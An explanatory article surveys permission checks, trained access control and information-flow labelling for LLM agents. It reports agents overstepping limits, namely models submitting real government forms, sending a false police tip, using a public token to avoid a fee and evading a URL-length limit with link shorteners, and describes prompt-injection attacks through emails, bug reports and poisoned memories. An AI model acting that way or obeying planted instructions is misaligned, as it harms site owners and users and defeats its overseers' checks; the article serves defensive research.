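Chen and colleagues distinguish checks on individual requests from boundaries such as a sandbox, which limits what a running program can access. Some of the request checks in Codex and OpenCode had gaps. In Codex, the sandbox still prevented the assistant from deleting files outside the project without approval. OpenCode had no sandbox around its command line, so a gap in the check was enough to allow such deletions.

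The counts include every possible outcome regardless of how likely or serious it is, so reading a harmless setting counts as much as deleting a database. They also treat a user who clicks through every prompt as a full participant. Gemini's Default mode requires the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes, which is a strong safeguard in principle but is likely to cause fatigue.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which its models had used this kind of spare authority on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It found the cases while reviewing transcripts of evaluations and internal use. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company described the real-world impact as minimal.

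Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The intended limit was clear in both cases, but the tools let the model cross it. Code that allowed submissions only to the practice site would have stopped the first error, provided that every submission passed through it.

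A rule against a specific action requires someone to think of that action first. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and did not intend to deceive. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later. Default denial, as in Progent, would have blocked the submission without anyone foreseeing it, because a task that didn't require submitting forms would have had no rule allowing it.

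In other cases, the website accepted a credential that the model was not supposed to use that way. A state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and Claude Mythos 5 used one to query the database directly and avoid a fee. The token was valid, so the server returned the data, although the agency had not meant to provide it for free.

The October cases show that an agent can exceed its authority without an attacker, simply because it is trying to finish a task. Ji and colleagues, like many designers of defences, assume that agents do so only when hostile text prompts them to. The published accounts of the cases don't give the total number of runs, so they don't show how often this happens without an attacker.

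Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also heavily restricted what models can do with its web fetch tool, as Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports. Some of its fetch tools already limited the length of web addresses, partly to block injection attacks. Several models had got around this limit by giving the tool a short address from a free link-shortening service, which redirected the request to the long address.

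## Can the model be trained to respect permissions?

Most of the checks described so far run in ordinary software that controls what reaches the model and what happens to its output. They work poorly when one paragraph mixes facts that Bob may read with facts he may not. If the budget review gives Project X's launch date, which all staff may know, in the same paragraph as its revenue, a search filter has to withhold both or pass on both. Some researchers would instead give the model the whole paragraph and train it to tell each user only what their permissions allow.

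### Permission rules in the prompt

The simplest approach, which needs no training, is to write the rules into the system prompt, for example that interns may receive only public information. The developer can change the rules at any time by editing the prompt.

How well written rules work depends heavily on the model. In a test on medical records, Sun and colleagues found that such rules cut leakage from about 97% to 9.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 42.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. Stronger models follow the rules better, though not reliably. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented company records with the disclosure policy in the prompt. Qwen2.5-14B revealed at least one forbidden fact in 46.52% of its answers, and the much more capable GPT-5.1 did so in 17.92%.

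### A secret key

Training can tie a model's behaviour to a credential. In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions on a protected subject only when the system prompt contains a secret key, a string of ten random tokens. The key works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here the developer plants one.

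The training data pairs a detailed answer with a refusal. When a question on the protected subject comes with the key, the detailed answer is the preferred one. Without the key, the refusal is. For ordinary questions, the detailed answer is always preferred. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. For a protected question with the key, divide the probability that the model now gives a response $y$ by the probability that a frozen copy from before this training gives it, and call the logarithm of the result $r(y)$. Training reduces

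$$
L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)
$$

Here $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favors the preferred response over the other more strongly than the frozen copy does. Examples without the key use the same formula, with both probabilities calculated from the question alone.

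Liu and colleagues tested three Llama models on questions from an online medical forum. The models had F1 scores between 99.75 and 100. F1 here combines the share of a model's answers that went to requests it should have answered with the share of such requests that it answered. The published figures imply that each model answered fewer than 1% of the medical questions that came without the key.

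In another test, the models learned facts about 200 invented authors, and the key protected 20 of them. The F1 scores were slightly lower, from 97.1 to 99.0, but a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 95.2, because only one request in eleven called for a refusal. The precision and recall imply that the Llama 3 model answered about 11% of the protected questions without the key, and that the two Llama 2 models answered about 17% and 1%.

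A company's problem is closer to the authors than to medicine, since Bob may know all about Project Y and nothing about Project X.

The researchers tested whether someone could guess the key by trying 30 random strings, ten each of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. The models refused every time. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{45}$ keys of ten tokens, so random guesses would fail even against a poor design. Harder tests would use keys with one wrong token, or prompts designed to get an answer without a key.

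The method has only two access levels, public and privileged, so finance and sales can't have separate secrets. It also uses one fixed key, and if that key leaks, the developer has to retrain the model with a new one. The protected facts stay in the same weights that serve everyone, so someone with a copy of the weights might recover those facts with a little further training, as with unlearning.

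### Writing out the permission check

Chain-of-Authorization replaces the secret with labels, which allows more than two levels. The application puts the user's labels in the system prompt and attaches labels to each document and tool. The model then writes three steps before it answers:

1. **Resources:** what the request draws on, and which labels that requires.
2. **Identity:** which labels the user holds.
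3. **Decision:** whether the two match.

If Bob asks about Project X's revenue, the model should write that the question is about Project X finance, that Bob's permission is for sales, and that these don't match, and then refuse. With documents, the model compares each passage's label with the user's permission in turn. With tools, it names the tool it needs and checks two permissions, one for the kind of object (system, information or communication) and one for reading or writing.

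Li and colleagues describe the process as

$$\pi_\theta(Y, T \mid X) = \pi_\theta(T \mid X)\,\pi_\theta(Y \mid X, T)$$

The model first generates the steps $T$ from the input $X$, then the answer $Y$ from both. Its training examples cover three kinds of user: those who hold every required label, those who hold other labels, and those who hold only a public one. Examples with the last two kinds of user end in a refusal.

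The table shows how accurately the trained models answered authorised users, across three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The last column compares this with fine-tuning on the same tasks without access control.

| Source | Test | Labels | Accuracy | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Weights** | WMDP: biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | 3 | 60–69% | −2.2 to +1.5 |
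| **Weights** | MMLU: academic and professional subjects | 57 | 56–63% | −10.3 to −3.1 |
| **Documents** | SQuAD: questions about encyclopaedia passages | 100 | 83–86% | −6.5 to −2.0 |
| **Documents** | COVID-QA: questions about medical papers | 1,234 | 58–62% | −8.0 to −2.3 |
| **Tools** | Mobile-Actions: commands for a phone | 5 | 95–96% | −0.6 to +0.3 |

Authorised users lost little accuracy on the two tests with the fewest labels and more on the others. For unauthorised users, the average refusal rate was close to 100% for weights, documents and tools alike, and the share of correct answers fell to nearly zero.

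The attack tests covered only knowledge in the weights, using WMDP. Eight attacks, including persuasive arguments and prompts that another model refined automatically, succeeded at most 0.27% of the time when the user held the wrong label. Users with no label got past the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, more often. It failed to refuse 6.5% of their questions without an attack and up to 9.1% with one.

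Li and colleagues report no such attacks on documents or tools, although prompt injection usually arrives through a document. For example, an email from Bob might state that the text below it is public, and the model might copy that claim into its resources step.

The attack tests also counted any response containing the word "Sorry" as a refusal, even though a response can apologise and still leak information. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) found in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* that smaller models such as Mistral-7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden database query.

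### What the comparisons measured

Li and colleagues also tested Permissioned LLMs, the method with a separate adapter for each domain. They could not apply it the same way to every dataset, so they trained a submodel for each label in WMDP and MMLU and filtered the documents for SQuAD and COVID-QA. Chain-of-Authorization handled all three sources the same way, which is much of its appeal.

Filtering does badly in this comparison, but it seems to have been tested on a model that wasn't trained for the task, while Chain-of-Authorization used one that was. On SQuAD with Qwen3-1.7B, authorised users got 31.95% of answers right with filtering, exactly the same as with the untrained base model, and 85% with Chain-of-Authorization. A company could fine-tune the model for the task and filter the documents as well. Counting refusals also puts filtering at a disadvantage, because a model that never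 received the budget review can't leak it, whether it refuses or guesses wrong.

Training has an advantage over removable adapters because a trained refusal can also cover knowledge that was in the model from the start. Removing an adapter returns the original model, which may already contain a good deal of knowledge about biology or cybersecurity.

SudoLM did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in its own. On WMDP, the models answered 24% to 35% of authorised users' questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. They also answered 79% to 100% of plain questions from users with the wrong label. However, Li and colleagues rebuilt the method with permission labels in the prompt instead of a single secret key. They also trained it on WMDP with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one twentieth of the rate for their own method. They say they searched for a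 good rate for every method. But at twice SudoLM's rate, their own method did no better than guessing, so SudoLM's poor results may be due more to how it was trained than to the method itself.

### Does the written step determine the answer?

An auditor would benefit if the written steps showed why Bob got an answer. Li and colleagues tested whether the steps affect the answer by inserting false statements into them on Qwen3-1.7B. The model normally answered an authorised user every time, but it refused every time when they inserted a contradiction at any one stage, such as a decision of "mismatch".

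The answer therefore depends on the written steps, but the experiment only pushed the model towards refusing. An attacker would want the opposite, a false "match" for Bob. If that made the model answer, anyone who could influence the written decision could bypass the permission check. If the model still refused, something besides the written decision would be controlling the answer.

The researchers also compared the model's internal states for authorised and unauthorised requests. These overlapped at the end of the prompt but formed separate clusters by the end of the written steps. This fits the claim that the model decides while writing the steps. But at that point the model has just written "match" or "mismatch", so the clusters may reflect little more than that word.

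Neither experiment shows that the resources step is complete. In the formula, the answer depends on $X$ as well as $T$, and $X$ still contains every passage the application supplied. The model might write that a question concerns marketing, correctly find that Bob may read marketing material, and then include the revenue figure in its answer. The steps in the log would still look consistent.

Two of the three steps don't need a model, since the application knows Bob's labels and ordinary code can compare them with the required ones. The resources step needs judgement only for knowledge in the weights. A company could let the model write that step, pause it while code makes the decision, and let it continue only if the labels match. Bob could still gain access if the model chose the wrong resource label or its answer went beyond that label, but not through a wrong comparison.

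Written reasoning can still make a model's judgements more accurate. When Klisura and colleagues removed it from their best system for checking database queries, its F1 score on refusals fell from 0.877 to 0.798.

The application should hide the reasoning steps from the user, since Bob could infer from "this requires Project X acquisition" that there may be an acquisition. Srivastav and colleagues train their models to put the reasoning and the answer in separate sections, but check only the answer for leaks, so the reasoning may still contain restricted facts.

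### Changing the model's internal activations

PERMIT and a related method, AAAC, change the model's calculations while it writes. As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Sun and colleagues gave models the same question under different permission rules and compared the activations. The activations differed mainly along a few directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers pass on 4,096 numbers per token, 17 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

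PERMIT adjusts the activations within a small set of such directions. For an activation $h$ and permission level $k$, it computes

$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\top}\big(\psi_k(Rh) - Rh\big)$$

The matrix $R$ reduces the activation's 4,096 numbers to 32, $\psi_k$ changes those 32 for the user's permission level, and $R^{\top}$ applies the change to the full activation with strength $\alpha$. In the offset version, $\psi_k(z) = W_k z + b_k$, where training chooses $W_k$ and $b_k$ so that the model gives the right answers for that level. The gated version multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a factor between 0 and 1. The model's original weights stay frozen in both versions.

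On Llama-3.1-8B, the offset version leaked in 0% of tests and the gated version in 0.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 2.5% and 11.0%. The application selects $\psi_k$, so Bob can't choose a different one by claiming to be an administrator. Such claims still had a small effect, because the restricted facts remained in the context. Under these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the offset version leaked 1.0% of the time, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt.

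PERMIT's evaluation checks for strings from forbidden fields. If a patient's restricted age is 35, "in her mid-thirties" would pass. Srivastav and colleagues used a language model as a judge to catch such cases. In one of their tests on clinical notes, 72% of the leaks that remained after training were approximations and another 23% were paraphrases, and string matching would miss many of these.

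AAAC requires no training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first average the activations from sample questions for each permission, which gives one "anchor" per permission. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the activations are from that user's anchor. It leaves them alone if they are close and refuses if they are very far away. In between, it adds

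$$v = \alpha(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j}(c_j - h)$$

Here $c_p$ is the anchor for the user's permission, and each $c_j$ is an anchor for a permission the user lacks. The chosen settings, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.02$, move the activation 60% of the way towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the others.

On invented questions about five company departments, AAAC reduced the violation rate, measured by how often restricted terms appeared, to between 0.5% and 0.9%. The rate was only 2.5% to 4.7% without any access rules, so the questions rarely brought out restricted terms. The attack results are more informative. Users who pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time against AAAC, compared with 28% to 31% when the rules were in the prompt and about 90% when there were no rules.

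Zhang and colleagues expect difficulty with unclear boundaries, legitimate overlaps between departments and answers that combine information from several departments. A single average only crudely describes what someone is allowed to know. For example, Alice, who works with both finance and sales, may not be near either department's anchor.

### Learning a rule that software can already check

Database queries are a useful test of learned rules because software can determine the right decision exactly. Klisura and colleagues added four roles to two public collections of databases, Spider and BIRD. One role could see everything, and the others could see only some tables or columns. Given a question in plain English, the model had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

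The researchers compared three designs. In the first, a single model decided whether to allow the request and wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. In the third, they fine-tuned a model on examples of both permitted and denied requests.

Fine-tuned Mistral-7B did best on Spider, the collection it had trained on, with an F1 score of 0.93 for refusals. On BIRD, which has longer and more detailed policies, it scored 0.66, while the systems with a separate checker scored 0.82 to 0.85. The fine-tuned model wrongly permitted access 8% of the time with short policies and 40% with long ones, which averaged about 23,000 characters. A checker based on GPT-4o-mini also did worse with long policies, with its rate rising from 5.5% to 33%.

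Ordinary code had produced the correct decisions for this experiment by comparing each query's tables and columns with the role's permissions. A real database can do the same before it returns any data, however long the policy is. A trained model can still be useful in front of the database, for example by explaining a refusal or suggesting a query that Bob may run. Its mistakes then waste his time but don't expose any data, because the database still checks every query.

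Permissions are harder for a model to learn when they aren't written down. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) sorted a public collection of instructions into groups by meaning and assigned the groups to 20 invented roles. Six language models had to learn from examples which roles could access which groups. When trained to answer or refuse directly, they wrongly granted access 24% to 34% of the time and wrongly refused it 17% to 23% of the time. When trained only to output yes or no, the same models wrongly granted access 20% to 31% of the time and wrongly refused it 5% to 12% of the time. Separating the decision from the answer mostly reduced wrong refusals.

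### Partial answers from mixed documents

Some users should receive only part of an answer, so a model needs more options than answering fully or refusing. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav and colleagues train models to vary the detail of an answer with the user's role. Their dataset, GRADIENT, contains invented company records that combine eight layers of sensitivity in ordinary prose. A record about a new mobile app includes its purpose, its expected speed, its $6.7 million cost and a plan to hire engineers away from a competitor. An intern may learn only the purpose. An analyst may also learn the speed and the cost, and only an executive may learn about the hiring plan.

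The researchers argue that filtering fails here because a model may need a restricted fact to write a safe version of it. For example, the model has to see the figures to tell an intern that the company had a good year. Labelling every sentence in a large company's files would also be impractical. Their method needs labels for the training examples, but the trained model works on unlabelled text.

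Ordinary fine-tuning did not teach models to respect permissions well. Its examples contained either a full answer or a refusal, because nobody can write out every acceptable partial answer for every role. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B leaked information in 55.69% of cases, compared with 46.52% when the rules were in the prompt.

The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours those with higher scores. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, judged whether each answer had the right level of detail for the role and whether it revealed any forbidden fact. For each leaked fact, the basic penalty was

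$$P = -3\,(0.85\,c + 0.15\,m)$$

Here $c$ is the judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, and $m$ is 1 for an exact disclosure, 0.9 for a paraphrase and 0.6 for an approximation. If the judge is certain, the model loses 3 points for giving the exact cost and 2.82 for rounding it, so it gains almost nothing by being vague about a forbidden number.

Training cut Qwen's leakage on GRADIENT from 46.52% to 6.28%, while 96% of its answers remained consistent with the record. The drop was similar when a model from another company, Mistral, judged the answers. Executives, a quarter of the test users, may see everything, so no answer to them counts as a leak. The rate after training for the other three roles together was therefore about 8%.

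The results varied with the model and the material. On clinical notes, Qwen's leakage fell from 58% to 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 45% to 38%. A third of those users were allowed to see the whole record, so Llama still leaked in more than half of its answers to the rest.

Filtering the finished answer also helped. When GPT-5.1 checked Qwen's drafts against the policy, leakage on GRADIENT fell to 10.42%. This required no training but added a model call for every answer. For common questions, a company could also have someone with full access write an approved summary and add it to the index with a wider access list. This keeps the restricted figures out of the model's context, but only for questions that somebody predicted.

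### What a learned rule can't guarantee

At a leakage rate of 8%, an intern who asked nine questions would have a better than even chance of learning something forbidden, if each question carried the same independent risk:

$$1 - 0.92^9 \approx 0.53$$

A determined user would do better by noticing which kinds of question work and asking more of them.

A system that leaks nothing in testing may still leak in use. PERMIT's test set had roughly 300 questions for each permission level, and a system that leaks on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of answering 300 without a leak. More testing would reduce this uncertainty for similar questions, but attackers look for unusual ones. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT in addition to existing access control.

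These methods also depend on correct input. Srivastav and colleagues assume that the role in the prompt is genuine, and treat prompt injection that changes it as a separate problem. Their roles are also nested, so each role can access everything the role below it can. Finance and human resources don't fit that pattern, because each has information the other isn't allowed to see.

Changes in permissions affect the methods differently:

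| Method | How the permission reaches the model | When Bob loses a permission | When the company adds a new restricted category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SudoLM** | A secret key in the prompt | Train with a new key, if Bob knows the old one | Train again, still with only two levels |
| **Chain-of-Authorization** | Labels in the input | Change his labels | Train the model on the new label |
| **PERMIT** | The application selects an adjustment | Select another adjustment | Train a new adjustment |
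| **AAAC** | The application selects an anchor | Select another anchor | Collect sample questions and compute a new anchor |
| **Contextual Candour** | A role in the prompt | Change his role | Train again with the new policy |

Moving Bob to an existing role is usually quick, but changing what a role may know can take much longer if the model learned the old policy in training. Each Qwen2.5-14B training run in *Contextual Candour* took 24 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, and the company would also have to test the retrained model before relying on it.

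A company can limit the damage from a trained model's mistakes by putting an ordinary filter in front of it. The filter would keep board decisions and acquisition plans out of an intern's context, and the model would decide how much detail to give from the remaining material. If the model made a mistake, the intern might learn a project's running costs, but not that the company was about to be sold. However, the filter would also remove what the model needed to safely summarize the board's decisions, so the intern would get no answer about them.

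## Labels that follow information across weights, context and tools

Even a well-trained model sometimes reveals a fact it should withhold, so a labelling system uses ordinary code, rather than the model, to control where information goes. The system attaches a label to each piece of information, gives every result the combined label of its sources, and checks that label before sending the result anywhere. The early system ADEPT labelled programs' output this way. In principle, the same rule can cover Project X's revenue whether it comes from the weights, a document or a tool.

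### Readers and writers

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of information, while an integrity label records who may have influenced it and therefore how far the system can rely on it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace both to work from the 1970s. Denning arranged labels in a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a combined label at least as strict as either. Bell and LaPadula's rule keeps sensitive information from reaching destinations that lack clearance for it. Biba's corresponding rule for integrity prevents unreliable sources from influencing actions that require reliable ones.

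Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use lists of readers as confidentiality labels. Let $S(x)$ be the people who may read $x$. If a text $z$ draws on $x_1, \dots, x_n$, only people who may read every source may read it:

$$S(z) = S(x_1) \cap \dots \cap S(x_n)$$

Lists of writers combine the other way. If $W(x)$ is everyone who could have written part of $x$, then

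$$W(z) = W(x_1) \cup \dots \cup W(x_n)$$

Most systems simplify integrity to two values, trusted and untrusted, and treat a result as untrusted if any of its sources is.

### A reply to Bob

Suppose Alice and Carol may read the budget review, and Alice and Bob may read an email that Bob sent her. Alice's assistant reads both and drafts a reply. The draft's readers are

$$\{\text{Alice}, \text{Carol}\} \cap \{\text{Alice}, \text{Bob}\} = \{\text{Alice}\}$$

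The assistant then proposes a tool call that would send the draft to Bob. A call may send $z$ to recipients $R$ only if $R \subseteq S(z)$. Bob is not in $S(z)$, so the software blocks the call. It would also block sending the draft to Carol, because the draft might repeat something from Bob's email. It would block a reply that only quoted Bob's question back to him, since the label covers everything the model wrote after reading both texts.

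Costa and colleagues call this check a confidentiality policy and pair it with an integrity policy, which lets an agent take a consequential action, such as sending mail or paying an invoice, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. Each policy blocks some actions that the other allows. An instruction in Bob's email could still make the assistant delete Alice's calendar if only the confidentiality policy applied. The integrity policy alone would let the assistant send Bob the revenue if Alice's own request led it to do so.

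### A label for the weights

The same intersection gives a label to a fine-tuned model. If $D$ is the set of documents it was trained on, then

$$S(\theta) = \bigcap_{d \in D} S(d)$$

This is the all-documents rule in another notation. A model trained on the budget review and on a sales report open to Alice and Bob gets the label {Alice}, and so does every answer it writes, including answers about football. The label is safe but coarse because it assumes that any training document may have influenced any answer. Separate adapters help because only the adapters loaded for a request contribute their labels.

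Only the readers in $S(\theta) \cap S(d) \cap S(g)$ may see an answer that draws on the weights, a document $d$ and a tool's result $g$. If Carol loses access to a training document, the software can remove her from $S(\theta)$ at once, without retraining the model.

Costa and colleagues leave this term out because they assume that the model is public and trusted. That assumption is reasonable for a general-purpose model but wrong for one trained on the budget review. Their design lets a company correct this by starting each conversation with the model's label instead of a public one.

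Integrity labels are harder to extend to the weights. Strangers wrote much of the web text in any large model's training data, so the union of writers would include them, and a strict system would treat every answer as untrusted. Designers have to exempt the weights from the rule for the model to be useful.

### Labels only get stricter

Each new source can remove readers from a label or lower its trust, but cannot add readers or raise trust. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that with $|U|$ people and $|T|$ levels of trust, a label can become more restrictive at most $|U| + |T| - 1$ times. With Alice, Bob, Carol and two levels of trust, that is four times. Since Alice's assistant reads only what Alice may read, its label usually ends with Alice as the only reader. The assistant can then still answer her but can no longer write to anyone else.

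Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. When they added the checks to a plain agent, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in the Slack tasks. The share hardly changed in travel, where the rules let most tools run after the agent had read untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to find the messages that influenced a response and then generate the response again from those messages alone. The new response can carry a looser label because the model received no other messages.

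### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A system can also keep the label from tightening by hiding strictly labeled material from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL splits the work between two models. According to Girrens and Wang, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it receives any outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages when the program needs information from them. The privileged model never receives what the quarantined model found, so an instruction in an email can't change the program.

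CaMeL also labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it, and checks these labels against a policy for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that simply allows outgoing mail, where an injected instruction could still send secrets in a plausible email. It also criticises the restricted Python that CaMeL uses for its programs, because features such as exceptions make it hard to verify in advance how information will flow.

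FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the current context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar:

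1. The mail tool returns the emails, and the software stores their text in a variable.
2. The planner asks an isolated model whether the variable contains a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. The planner reads that answer.
4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into a second variable.
5. The planner passes the second variable to the calendar tool.

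FIDES records the type of each value in its label, so a policy can reject free text from an untrusted source but accept a yes-or-no answer, which gives the planner only one bit of information. The planner may also open a variable and read all of it, but the context then takes on the variable's label. In CaMeL, by contrast, the plan can't depend on what the tools return.

FIDES, running on GPT-4o with the checks on, completed an average of 50% of tasks across AgentDojo's four task groups. A plain agent completed 42% with the same checks and 84% without them. The checks stopped every attack, whereas the plain agent without them carried out 152. The experiment did not use the restriction to yes-or-no answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks needed. It also hid untrusted material but not confidential material.

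### Who enforces the rules in FIDES

In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, the language model only proposes a tool call. Ordinary code in the surrounding loop compares the call's labels with the policy and stops the call if they don't match. This contradicts *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), which states that the model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement. That would leave FIDES open to anyone who can confuse the model. Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES in their tests.

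The model chooses which variables to open. With the policy checks off, FIDES still hid untrusted text in variables, but the planner could open them and follow what it read, so 21 attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded with the checks on. A confused model can therefore tighten its own label and fail at the task, but it can't loosen a label or skip the check.

Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. The software that runs each tool checks the labels. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an assistant that sorts bug reports. A public report contains instructions to read a file of secret keys and post it as a comment. The assistant may follow them and read the file, but the file is labelled private and the comment tool accepts only public material, so the software blocks the comment.

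### Fewer approvals

Many agents already ask a person before every consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these agents are the fair baseline for label systems, which need to ask only when a call fails its check. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and policies so that the planner can look for a way to do the task without approval, and it requires the planner to justify opening a variable.

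The table shows results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. Approvals are totals for the tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Asks before every consequential action** | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| **Labels alone** | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| **FIDES** | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| **Prudentia** | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks overall, 75.7% to 73.2%.

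Part of the saving comes from endorsement, in which a person declares untrusted data trustworthy. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, Alice can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But her endorsement covers the whole email, including any text she can't see or doesn't read, and the agent may act on all of it. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people would reject harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show how often a hurried user would endorse a malicious email.

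### Checking the plan before it runs

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, writes a complete plan for each request and checks every flow of information in it before any tool runs. Its planning language has only six kinds of step and no arithmetic, so software can trace where each value will go. If the plan breaks a rule, SPA rejects it and doesn't let the planner try again, since repeated attempts might produce a plan that gets past the check.

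SPA also keeps labels on results that it saves for later. Suppose the assistant saves a supplier's invoice on Monday, and Alice asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. An attacker may have changed the bank account on the invoice without adding any instructions for the model. The account number still has its untrusted label, so the payment tool rejects it.

The tool would also reject the account number on an honest invoice, because that number comes from outside the company too. SPA's label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly by rejecting plans that, as in this example, used outside data in a sensitive action. The checks improved security very little on this test, because planning in advance had already limited attacks to 4 successes in 949 attempts, all of which the checks stopped.

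SPA treats the answer shown to the user as a destination with its own policy and replaces forbidden items with a marker. Costa and colleagues treat answers as inconsequential and check only tool calls, though their design could check answers too. A company that serves both Alice and Bob needs to check the answers as well.

### Recovering from a blocked call

Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to give a blocked agent ways to continue. The agent can open a temporary branch of the conversation, read an untrusted web page there, and bring back only a few values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. The page itself never enters the main conversation. When a tool call fails its check, the software lists the remedies the company has registered, such as asking a manager to approve that exact call.

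APPA also checks a call against the label that will apply after the tool runs. One of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single operation. A system that checked only the label from before the call would allow this, because the label would not reflect the ledger until after the tool had sent it.

On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote, APPA completed 88% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna. Completion fell to 56.5% without the branches and to 35% without the list of remedies, but no attack succeeded in either case. Attacks on FIDES succeeded at rates of 26% to 35% in the same tests. Those rates reflect the policies that the researchers wrote for FIDES more than the system itself, because the policies left out several of the rules that the scenarios tested, such as getting an outside approval first.

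### Labels in a programming language

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write short programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject a program that uses a forbidden operation. An existing library, LIO, tracks the label while the program runs. An agent that reads untrusted text keeps its tools but drops to the privileges of whoever wrote the text, as in the rule of thumb David C repeated.

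AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer distinguish between the systems, because four recent models resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack tasks without any policy. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a complete takeover by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's text whenever it read an attack. Depending on the model, between 114 and 310 of 735 such attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with policies. With policies on, their system completed roughly twice as many ordinary Slack tasks as CaMeL.

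The table brings the results together. The tests and models differ too much for a ranking.

| System | Test | Successful attacks, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **FIDES** | AgentDojo | 0 | 61% | 50% |
| **SPA** | AgentDojo | 0 of 949 | 53% | 29% |
| **APPA** | AgentThreatBench | 0 of 720 | – | 64–77% |
| **APPA** | Bench-Corp | 0 of 600 | 90–93% | 87–91% |
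| **Language-Based Agent Control** | AgentDojo Slack tasks, with forced attacks | 0 of 735 per model | 67–76% | 40–48% |

### Wrong labels

The zeros in the table depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo ever placed an attack in it, so their labels were guaranteed to match the attacks. A company has no list of where attacks will appear, so it must decide whether to trust a calendar entry, a file name or a customer's address.

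Microsoft's version of FIDES treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can expose a secret or let an attack through. Microsoft has asked developers whether a stricter default would be better. APPA instead records the label as unknown and lets the agent continue until it attempts a sensitive call. APPA then uses a registered method to work out the label, or blocks the call if there is none.

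*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the code that combines them among the parts that an attacker must not be able to change. It describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a web page or document planted instructions in the assistant's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server in the address of an invisible image. Saving the planted memory as one of the user's preferences effectively gave it a trusted label. If the memory had kept an untrusted label from its source, a check could have stopped it from directing what the app did.

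### Choices and timing

Labels follow data, but an agent can also reveal a secret through what it decides to do. Suppose the assistant looks up Project X's revenue, then sends Bob the canteen menu if the revenue is above $5 million and the holiday calendar if it is not. Bob is allowed to read both files, so a check on the attachment passes either way, yet he learns something about the revenue.

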